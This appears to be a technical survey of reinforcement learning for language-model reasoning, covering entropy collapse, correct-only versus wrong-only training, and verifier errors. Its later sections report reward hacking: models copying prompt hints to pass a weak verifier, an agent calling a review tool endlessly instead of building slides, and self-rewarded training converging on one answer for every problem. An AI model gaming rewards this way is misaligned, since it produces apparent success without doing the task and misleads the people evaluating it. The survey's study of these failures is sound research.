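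Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes strategies until the model has too few to sustain its accuracy, which then collapses. They name one exception, GPQA, a science test with four choices per question. The same few answers are correct for many of its questions, so the second theorem's conditions fail and concentration needn't hurt accuracy.

The first theorem doesn't obviously lead to collapse, because a model with one reliable method per prompt has lost variety but can still answer every prompt correctly. The planning models kept perfect accuracy on their training pairs with a single path for each. Their falling accuracy on new pairs fits Huang and colleagues' account better, since the second theorem concerns test questions.

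A third theorem shows why a KL penalty may not prevent collapse. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to $\beta$, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. With two strategies that the reference model uses equally often, a reward gap of 0.18 at $\beta=0.04$ is enough for a 99–1 split. If the strategies are equally good, this theorem predicts no collapse.

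Their analysis covers policy-gradient objectives without an added likelihood term, but their remedy, Mesh Learning, includes one. Before training, another language model writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem. The trained model answers under each description, which ensures that the samples contain several strategies. A balancing term then compares how much each strategy has grown:

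$$J_S=D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\text{softmax}(g)\big),\qquad g_i=z_i-z_i^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the average log-probability of the correct answers that use strategy $i$, and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same average under the model before reinforcement learning. Training multiplies $J_S$ by 0.00001 and subtracts it from the reward objective. If the average log-probability of one of four strategies has risen by 2 nats and the others haven't changed, then before weighting, the term pushes the first one down with strength 0.46 and each of the others up with strength 0.15.

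This auxiliary likelihood term is applied to the model's own correct answers, but it raises the probability of only the less common strategies and lowers that of the more common ones. A positive-example loss raises the probability of all of them, and in a typical batch it raises the most common strategy the most. Whether such a term narrows a model's output therefore depends on how it weights the different correct answers.

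The experiments separate the balancing term from the method descriptions. Scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts per problem.

| Training | AIME 2026, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.2 | 43.3 | 69.6 | 81.6 |
| GRPO with method descriptions | 10.0 | 43.3 | 69.6 | 81.6 |
| Mesh Learning | 13.3 | 56.7 | 73.4 | 86.8 |

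The descriptions alone made almost no difference, so the gains depend on the balancing term. Huang and colleagues didn't test that term without the descriptions. The largest gain, 13.4 points, is about four of the 30 problems on AIME, and the results table includes no error ranges. Mesh Learning still led the other methods at 128 attempts per problem, which suggests that it preserved some approaches that ordinary training had made too rare to find.

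## Experiments on learning from correct answers alone

Experiments that train a model only on its correct answers give a rough measure of how much reinforcing those answers narrows its output. A positive-example loss adds weight to the part of GRPO's loss that reinforces correct answers, so training with that part alone shows whether the extra weight tends to narrow or broaden the output.

Training on correct answers alone doesn't show how much a small added loss term would affect a model. Adding a positive-example loss with a weight of 0.1 to GRPO changes the ratio of positive to negative weight from 1:1 to 1.2:1 at a 50% success rate, and to about 1.7:1 at 2% or 98%. Training on correct answers alone removes the negative weight entirely. If learning from wrong answers preserves variety, a model that still does so could behave quite differently.

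### What each half does to one group

Take the earlier prompt with correct answers A and B and wrong answer C, and the same group of three As and five Cs. Suppose that correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. The pushes on the logits are:

| Answer | Probability | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| B (correct, not sampled) | 0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
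| C (wrong) | 0.60 | −0.23 | −0.25 |

Training only on correct answers lowers the probability of B, because raising the probability of A reduces that of every other answer. Training only on wrong answers raises the probability of B, because the probability removed from C goes to the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities.

Averaged over all possible groups, however, the two kinds of training give each answer the same push (+0.18 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.24 for C), because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of correct ones by the same amount. Any difference in results must therefore come from chance variation between groups, from clipping and reused samples, or from details such as the effective step size.

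Chance variation in the sampled answers affects the two methods on different prompts. On a prompt the model always solves, correct-only training keeps reinforcing whichever answers happened to come up, while wrong-only training does nothing. Wrong-only training instead suppresses whichever answers came up on prompts the model always fails, where correct-only training has no effect. As the model solves more prompts, the noise from solved prompts grows under correct-only training.

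### Correct-only and wrong-only training on MATH

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* calls the two halves positive and negative sample reinforcement, and trains separate models on each. The experiments used MATH's 7,500 training problems, with eight answers per problem. Both versions kept the clip at 0.2 but had no KL penalty, while the PPO and GRPO runs had a small one. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

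| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

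Correct-only training raised pass@1 on all three benchmarks and gave the highest pass@1 on two of them. But its score rose more slowly with extra attempts and fell below the original model's from $k=4$ on MATH and $k=8$ on AMC23. On MATH, the share of problems still unsolved after 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME result is much weaker evidence, because the gap at $k=256$ is one problem out of 30.

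Wrong-only training matched or beat the original model at every value of $k$ tested. On MATH and AMC23, the improvement shrank as $k$ grew, and the two models tied at $k=256$. On AIME 2025, the improvement was larger at $k=256$ (6.6 points) than at $k=1$ (3.9 points), though 6.6 points is only two problems out of 30. So learning from mistakes made correct answers more frequent without lowering the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Only the AIME result suggests that it also increased the number of problems the model could solve.

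Entropy followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly under correct-only training, stayed near the original level under wrong-only training, and fell to values in between under PPO and GRPO. Correct-only training also produced the largest share of prompts with eight correct answers out of eight, and on those prompts it keeps reinforcing whichever answers the model sampled.

The result was starker for Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. The experiment trained it in direct mode. Wrong-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores when reasoning at length. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The paper's explanation is that correct-only training reinforced the model's dominant way of answering in direct mode and so suppressed a better one.

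Weighted-REINFORCE, which the paper derives from these results, keeps both halves but multiplies the positive one by 0.1. It scored best or tied for best on MATH for every $k$ up to 64. Adding a positive-example loss does the opposite, giving the positive half more relative weight. The positive half still seems useful in small amounts, because training only on wrong answers made the model worse after hundreds of gradient steps and Weighted-REINFORCE did not.

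### Results on other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) disputes how far the success of wrong-only training generalises. "Polarity" means whether an answer is correct or wrong, and the paper compares training on each polarity alone with DAPO, which uses both. The three models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

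On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers alone or wrong answers alone improved the training reward, though less than training on both. On the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either one alone reduced average accuracy and pass@32 on AIME 2025, and both drops grew as training continued. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model on which wrong-only training matched DAPO's pass@32. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Tang and colleagues' curves run to about 5,000 steps, while wrong-only training began to do harm after hundreds of steps in the earlier experiments.

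When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct answers, its reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to state a final answer with no working. Asked for the area of a triangle with altitudes 12, 15 and 20, it wrote only "150". That answer is right, but Tang and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking because the model was guessing instead of reasoning. When the model was trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated and it sometimes wrote garbled text in several scripts. Repeatedly suppressing likely wrong answers moves probability to other tokens, including nonsense.

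Correct-only training also made answers steadily shorter, while wrong-only training made them longer. To see whether the models were finding new methods, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare solutions to 60 AIME problems with those from before training. Between steps 25 and 100, the share of new reasoning paths fell from 18.3% to 10.0% under correct-only training and from 23.3% to 20.0% under DAPO, but rose from 25.0% to 38.3% under wrong-only training. This share measures exploration, not the quality of the new paths.

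Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both correct and wrong answers, which comes closer to testing an added loss. They multiplied the advantages of either the correct or the wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the others unchanged. More weight on correct answers made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy and shortened the answers. The ratio between the weights mattered more than their size, and the best validation score came from giving correct answers half as much weight as wrong ones.

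Even the doubled positive weight in this sweep exceeds the ratio of 1.2:1 to 1.7:1 that a positive-example loss at a weight of 0.1 would produce. The sweep is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at small weights. *VAPO* raised its score by adding positive weight, but it used PPO with a value model, where the starting balance is different.

### Training on non-negative advantages

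*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits the signal by advantage instead of by raw reward. This changes training on solved prompts, where GRPO's advantages are zero and contribute no gradient, even when the model trains only on non-negative advantages.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 17,000 maths problems. The table shows results averaged over five maths benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. "Steps" means optimiser steps on each batch of samples.

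| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.40 | 68.35 |
| GRPO, one step | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| GRPO, four steps | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 |
| Advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.30 | 67.65 |
| Advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.70 | 73.49 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.66 | 73.19 |

Training on non-negative advantages gave the lowest entropy of any method compared, and the trained model's pass@64 ended slightly below the original model's. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Plain replay of successes caused a similar collapse in Qin and colleagues' work, and self-distillation on correct answers made Li and colleagues' chemistry model fail sooner.

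But entropy had nearly collapsed in ordinary GRPO as well, falling from 0.118 with one step per batch to 0.018 with four. If the runs with only one sign of advantage also took four steps per batch, removing the negative advantages lowered entropy only slightly more, to 0.015. In that case, reusing samples reduced entropy much more than removing the negative advantages did, although removing them lowered pass@64 by a further 3.6 points.

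Jin and colleagues' remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. In the entropy-guided version, $\lambda$ starts at zero and stays between 0 and 1. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at least 0.2 and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Two simpler versions, which raise $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule, averaged 44.85% and 45.05%.

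The entropy-guided version beat four-step GRPO by only 0.67 points in accuracy and by about 2 points on pass@64. It did worse outside maths, scoring 6.89% on programming problems from LiveCodeBench compared with GRPO's 12.37%. Across the training methods, accuracy on that benchmark had a correlation of −0.89 with entropy, so keeping entropy high isn't always desirable.

Accuracy can still rise without a fall in entropy. With an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training, average accuracy was 45.35%, slightly above four-step GRPO, and final entropy was 0.309.

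### Choosing which successes to reinforce

Reducing the weight on all correct answers is imprecise, because training on some of them increases variety. Tang and colleagues found that extra weight on unlikely tokens in correct answers raised entropy, while extra weight on likely ones lowered it. The pattern reversed for wrong answers, where penalising likely tokens raised entropy.

Their method, A3PO, therefore gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and to likely tokens in wrong ones, then reduces that weight to normal as training proceeds. It beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on the three models, averaged over five reasoning benchmarks. Removing the extra weight on correct answers lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on three maths benchmarks from 53.2% to 50.8%. This is direct evidence that reinforcing successes more strongly can help if the extra weight goes to the right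 tokens. An ordinary positive-example loss gives likely and unlikely tokens the same weight.

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, select whole answers instead of tokens. They estimate how much each answer in a group will change the policy's entropy:

$$h_g=\frac{A_g}{G}\,(s_g-\bar s)$$

Here $A_g$ is the answer's advantage, $G$ is the group size, $s_g$ is the answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability divided by its length) and $\bar s$ is the group's average surprisal. Suppose $G=8$ and $\bar s=0.5$. A correct answer with advantage +1 and surprisal 0.3 has $h_g=-0.025$, so reinforcing it should lower entropy. One with surprisal 0.9 has $h_g=+0.05$.

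The method works in four stages:

1. Delete the answer with the most negative estimate, and repeat until the estimates of the remaining answers sum to zero or more.
2. Restore any deleted answers whose advantage isn't positive. Likely correct answers lower entropy more under ordinary gradient steps than unlikely wrong ones with the same estimate.
3. Subtract a probability-weighted average from the remaining advantages.
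4. Make the usual GRPO update.

Without the subtraction, deleting correct answers would leave the group with too much negative weight. Every answer that didn't appear in the group, good or bad, would then gain probability, as B did in the wrong-only column above.

Over three models and ten benchmarks, GRPODropout beat GRPO by an average of 1.55 points while training on 12.1% fewer answers. At the end of training, its entropy was about 5.5 times GRPO's on the training prompts and 3.6 times on held-out prompts. Deng and colleagues improved GRPO by removing some of the answers that a positive-example loss would reinforce a second time. The method also changes how much weight the remaining answers carry, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing answers.

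### RAFT and its late slowdown

The main opposing evidence comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They tested RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples several answers per prompt, keeps the correct ones and raises their log-likelihood. RAFT uses this positive-example loss alone, without a reinforcement-learning objective. RAFT++ replaces the log-likelihood with PPO's clipped ratio but still trains only on correct answers.

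The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. Xiong and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT came close to PPO, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. A model can evidently get most of the accuracy gain of reinforcement learning without a penalty on wrong answers. This is compatible with the results on MATH, where correct-only training was also within about two points of GRPO at pass@1 and did worse relative to GRPO only with more attempts. Xiong and colleagues report no pass@k, so their scores can't show whether RAFT++ also lost coverage.

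Xiong and colleagues' training curves do show narrowing. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Its progress slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. They attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration. When they raised the upper clip parameter from 0.20 to 0.28 on the Llama model, entropy stabilised and performance late in training improved.

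That result makes it harder to use these experiments as evidence about an added likelihood loss. When a model is trained only on correct answers with a clipped ratio, only the upper clip can take effect, and Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that the upper clip lowers entropy. Some of the narrowing in such runs may therefore come from the clip, which a positive-example loss like VAPO's doesn't have.

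Removing the clip from RAFT++ but keeping the ratio made it perform worse than plain RAFT. This may be because an unclipped ratio pushes harder on a token as its probability rises, whereas a log-likelihood loss pushes with constant strength. The result is therefore weak evidence about an unclipped likelihood term. Jin and colleagues removed the clip from GRPO while training on both correct and wrong answers, and accuracy barely changed.

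Xiong and colleagues also examined which wrong answers are harmful. Starting from REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, they got the largest improvement by dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong. Dropping prompts whose answers were all correct helped little. Reinforce-Rej drops both kinds of prompt and matches GRPO. They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts with no correct answer. However, this explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those prompts zero advantage but didn't raise the reward by itself.

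### Which problems gain and which lose

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) studied which problems a model could no longer solve when pass@k fell. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 maths problems, using ordinary reinforcement learning on both correct and wrong answers, with no added loss.

In the run that Nguyen and colleagues analyse most closely, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose throughout, but pass@256 dropped below the original model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Success rates rose mostly on problems that the original model already solved often, and tended to fall on problems that it rarely solved. They call this outcome winner-take-all.

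Their explanation starts from how an update on one answer affects another. For a small learning rate $\eta$, training on answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ by about

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how similar the two gradients are. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference. To track it, they sampled four answers per training problem from the original model and measured how each update changed the log-probabilities of the correct ones. These log-probabilities fell more and more as training went on. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with a larger drop in pass@128.

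On-policy sampling makes the damage from the interference last. When the model often solves a problem, nearly every batch includes correct answers to it, so training can reverse a harmful update. But the model samples few or no correct answers to problems it rarely solves, and recovery becomes less likely as those answers become rarer. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, it may become more confident in that answer.

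A positive-example loss pooled over the batch, like VAPO's, could make this worse, because it gives more weight to problems with many correct answers and keeps reinforcing those answers after GRPO's signal has reached zero. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such a loss. Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems with a low success rate. To preserve earlier behaviour, it adds a forward KL term, which normally works like a likelihood loss on a fixed model's samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k at large $k$ rose during training with SELF and fell with GRPO.

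### Rise and collapse in programming tasks

Continued training can also reduce average accuracy sharply. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming with REINFORCE and an automatic grader that passes or fails each program. In one 200-step run with the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero, although the task and data stayed the same. Lin interprets the fall as the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that had earned reward.

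That run used a single random seed. To test the pattern more thoroughly, Lin trained models in chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each continuing from the one before. The table gives pass@1 at the end of the chain for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
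| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

REINFORCE without early stopping ended at 11.8%. The early-stopping rule starts each campaign from the best checkpoint of the previous one and limits it to three more steps than the previous campaign took to peak. The rule helped REINFORCE, but one of the three GRPO chains that used it still collapsed in its final campaign.

These runs are evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, with no added loss. GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones, yet its score fell by about 17 points from peak to end within a campaign, the same as REINFORCE's. GRPO's final score was better because it kept more of its ability from one campaign to the next. A penalty on wrong answers therefore doesn't guarantee stability. Penalties on the KL divergence and on changes to important weights didn't prevent the collapse either.

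### Differences between the experiments

The experiments have more in common than their different conclusions might suggest:

| Study | Signal tested | Models | Training task | Largest $k$ in pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* | Correct only, wrong only, both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 256 |
| Tang and colleagues | Correct only, wrong only, both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base, distilled Qwen 7B | Reasoning problems with checkable answers | 32 |
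| Jin and colleagues | Advantages of one sign, both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 64 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Correct only, both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Both | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 256 |
| Lin | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma-3-4B | Programming | 1 |

Five of the six used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their agreement that entropy falls is partly repeated evidence about one model. Wrong-only training also did best on this model, probably because its maths pretraining had already made good answers fairly likely. Lin's Gemma run, which rose to 32.8% and ended at zero, used only one seed.

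The amount of training data ranges from 7,500 problems in the MATH experiments to about 860,000 in Xiong and colleagues' source set. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further when they trained on smaller or less varied sets. Correct-only training might therefore narrow a model less when the model rarely trains on the same problem twice, but none of these experiments varied both the size of the training set and the share of correct answers.

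Few of the comparisons measure variation between training runs. Lin gives intervals over three to five seeds for the main chains, and Tang and colleagues report error ranges for their benchmark scores. The main results tables for the MATH experiments, RAFT, and Jin and colleagues' reweighting give one number per method. Sampling 256 answers per problem makes the estimate for a trained model more precise, but it can't show whether a second run with another seed would have lost the ability to solve the same problems.

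## When the rewarded answers are wrong

Reinforcing a model's correct answers can narrow its output even if the verifier is always accurate. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the same updates make those answers more common. An exploit is a kind of wrong answer that the verifier reliably accepts. For example, a list of every number from 1 to 1,000 passes a check for whether the response contains "408".

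### An exploit under a likelihood loss

A likelihood loss on accepted answers doesn't distinguish an exploit from a sound solution. It favours whichever is more common, just as it does with two correct answers.

The lack of a clip matters especially for exploits, because they can have the highest target ratios. Suppose the model passes the check 20% of the time overall, but 100% of the time after a token that starts the list of numbers. That token's target ratio is 5, the largest possible on that prompt. If its probability was 0.01, the clipped loss with VAPO's upper limit stops raising it at 0.0128 in that batch, while the likelihood loss keeps raising it toward 0.05. The clip only delays the rise, since the clipped loss alone could take the probability past 0.05 in seven batches.

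The two kinds of likelihood loss behave differently once someone repairs the verifier. A loss on fresh answers stops reinforcing the exploit from the next batch on, because the repaired verifier rejects it. VAPO's version might speed up recovery, because it reinforces each correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

After a repair, a replay buffer still holds the old exploits with their original rewards. In self-imitation learning, the weight on such an entry (its return minus the value estimate) can then grow. If an exploit earned a return of 1 and the value model predicted 0.9, the weight was 0.1. Once new failures lower the estimate to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9, so the repair can temporarily strengthen the push toward the exploit. SPEAR limits the damage because it replays each stored attempt only once. Emptying the buffer or rescoring its contents after a repair would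 avoid the problem in both methods.

These effects are inferences from the update rules, not experimental results.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Verifier errors do less harm when they are random. Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects each right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer contains. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, the chance of acceptance is

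$$a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

and its gradient is $(1-a-b)\,\nabla p$. With both error rates at 10%, the average policy gradient keeps its direction and 80% of its size. The direction reverses only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. In practice training would suffer earlier, because the errors also add noise and the useful signal shrinks.

A likelihood loss divides this gradient by the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, so random errors weaken the gradient most on hard prompts. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, the weight on $\nabla p$ is 100 with a perfect verifier and 16 with one that accepts 5% of wrong answers. If it solves the prompt half the time, the weight drops from 2.0 to 1.8. Replay makes random errors harder to average out because it reuses one mistaken acceptance instead of drawing a new verdict.

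Unlike a random error, an exploit earns the reward every time. A model that produces it more often gets more reward, so these errors become more common with training even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Some models in *Exploration vs Exploitation* improved on MATH-500 when trained with purely random rewards, so a rise in accuracy under noisy rewards doesn't by itself show that training tolerates the noise.

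### How many wrong answers training can tolerate

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse policy-gradient training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), exploits ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For very small, exact gradient steps, the odds of an exploit against a correct answer change at the rate

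$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p\,(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts, $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are exploits, and each $\bar s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of one group. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so a rise in exploits can lead to a further rise.

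In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer of each type, each with its own logit. The first term in the brackets is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so exploits gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. A likelihood loss, which replaces the reward gradient with $\nabla\log p$ on that prompt, would multiply the rate by $1/p$, speeding up the change without moving the 50% threshold.

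When answers share parameters, the threshold can be lower. Moya and colleagues simulated this with small policies that choose among answers with shared features:

| Share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start | Share of all answers that were correct, during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rose throughout |
| 30% | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | Fell throughout |

Acceptance rose in all three cases. In this simulation, training tolerated a starting share of 10% wrong answers among those accepted, at least for the length of the run. This doesn't show that training would tolerate a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, because on hard problems a much lower error rate can make half of the accepted answers wrong.

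### GRPO with a verifier that checks two digits

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak verifier. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer therefore has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

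Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers that the verifier would reject (40%). They then ran ordinary GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. They used no KL penalty or added likelihood loss. The optimiser took at most one step per batch, so clipping would have had no effect.

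On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred with all five random seeds. With a different starting mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The experiment shows how strongly GRPO can amplify an exploit the model already uses, but not how easily a model discovers one, because fine-tuning had taught the model to copy hints. Copied hints and other accepted errors made up 56% of accepted answers at the start, which is above the threshold even in the simplest case. The experiment also provides no evidence about the effect of an added likelihood loss, since every run used plain GRPO or GRPO with a correction against exploits.

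### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

In another case, a model found an exploit that nobody had planted. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO to research a topic and build a slide presentation, using 14 tools over up to 35 turns. The reward for each action was the change it made to the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation added another 0.1.

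One tool, `review_deck`, reports on the current slides without changing them. Calling it always counted as a success, even when there were no slides. After 1,000 training steps, the model called it on all 35 turns and made no slides, earning a reward of 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total.

The training reward gave no warning. It kept rising as the model stopped doing the task:

| Training steps | Average training reward | Quality score at a nearby checkpoint |
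|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.72 (step 200) |
| 300–349 | −0.24 | 0 (step 300) |
| 500 and later | −0.13 to −0.08 | 0 (step 1,000) |

At step 300, the model still took two useful actions before it began reviewing an empty presentation. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the varied rewards at that stage as a healthy sign, but testing the model showed that they were not.

They give three causes for the collapse:

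- The bonus for successful calls favoured a tool that can't fail.
- Training had no KL penalty, so small changes could add up over many steps.
- GRPO sampled only two answers per prompt. With two different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1.

These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them by changing one setting at a time. Endless reviewing also wasn't the best policy under the stated rewards, since a finished presentation with a quality score of 0.72 would earn more than twice as much from the quality changes alone. The model had settled on a safe source of small rewards, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe as a local optimum.

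This experiment, like the two-digit one, used ordinary GRPO, so it provides no evidence about an added likelihood loss. But it suggests a risk for methods such as SPEAR, whose replay buffer can hold failed attempts that made many tool calls.

### Reward for agreeing with the majority

In its purest form, self-reinforcement uses no outside verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), in which a model answers each problem 32 times. The most common final answer becomes the label, and every response that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. Training is otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty and no added likelihood loss.

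This works at first because the majority answer is more often right than a single response. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems. Each time, the model's best accuracy on separate tests was about twice its starting accuracy. For two of the training sets, that best accuracy roughly matched the best result of training with the true answers.

On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training with the true answers kept improving the model over the same period. The fall coincided with sudden jumps in the self-assigned reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. The collapsed model had high token entropy because it wrote nearly random text, but it ended with almost the same final answer for every problem. Extended training on the MATH problems led to a similar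 collapse.

A model that gives the same final answer to every problem earns the maximum reward of 1 for each response, because all its responses agree. A model that is always right also earns 1, so the reward does not distinguish between the two. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

Their alternative, CoVo, also evaluates the reasoning before the final answer. It divides a response into steps and checks, after each step, which of the sampled final answers has the highest probability under the model. A response gets a higher reward if its intermediate steps favor its own final answer early and consistently. A separate bonus rewards exploration. On MATH-500, CoVo brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2%, compared with 51.0% for a majority-vote method and 51.8% for GRPO with true answers.

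Those scores don't show whether CoVo prevents collapse in long training runs. If every response ends in "0", the intermediate steps have no other answer to point to, so the consistency measure is at its maximum. Only the exploration bonus could then discourage that shortcut.

### Why training on many problems can bring collapse

The argument about maximum reward shows that collapse is possible but doesn't explain when it happens. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and learning then stopped. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites similar results from He and colleagues, who found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

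Ding explains the difference with a model in which each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The logit for answering + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is shared by all of them. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for a particular number or format. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each problem.

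With three responses per problem, the majority reward changes a logit on average by

$$F=p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the current probability of +. This is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below, so each problem moves toward whichever answer is already ahead. Over the whole training set, the logits change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

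where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term makes the model more confident in its current answer to each problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every problem in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink.

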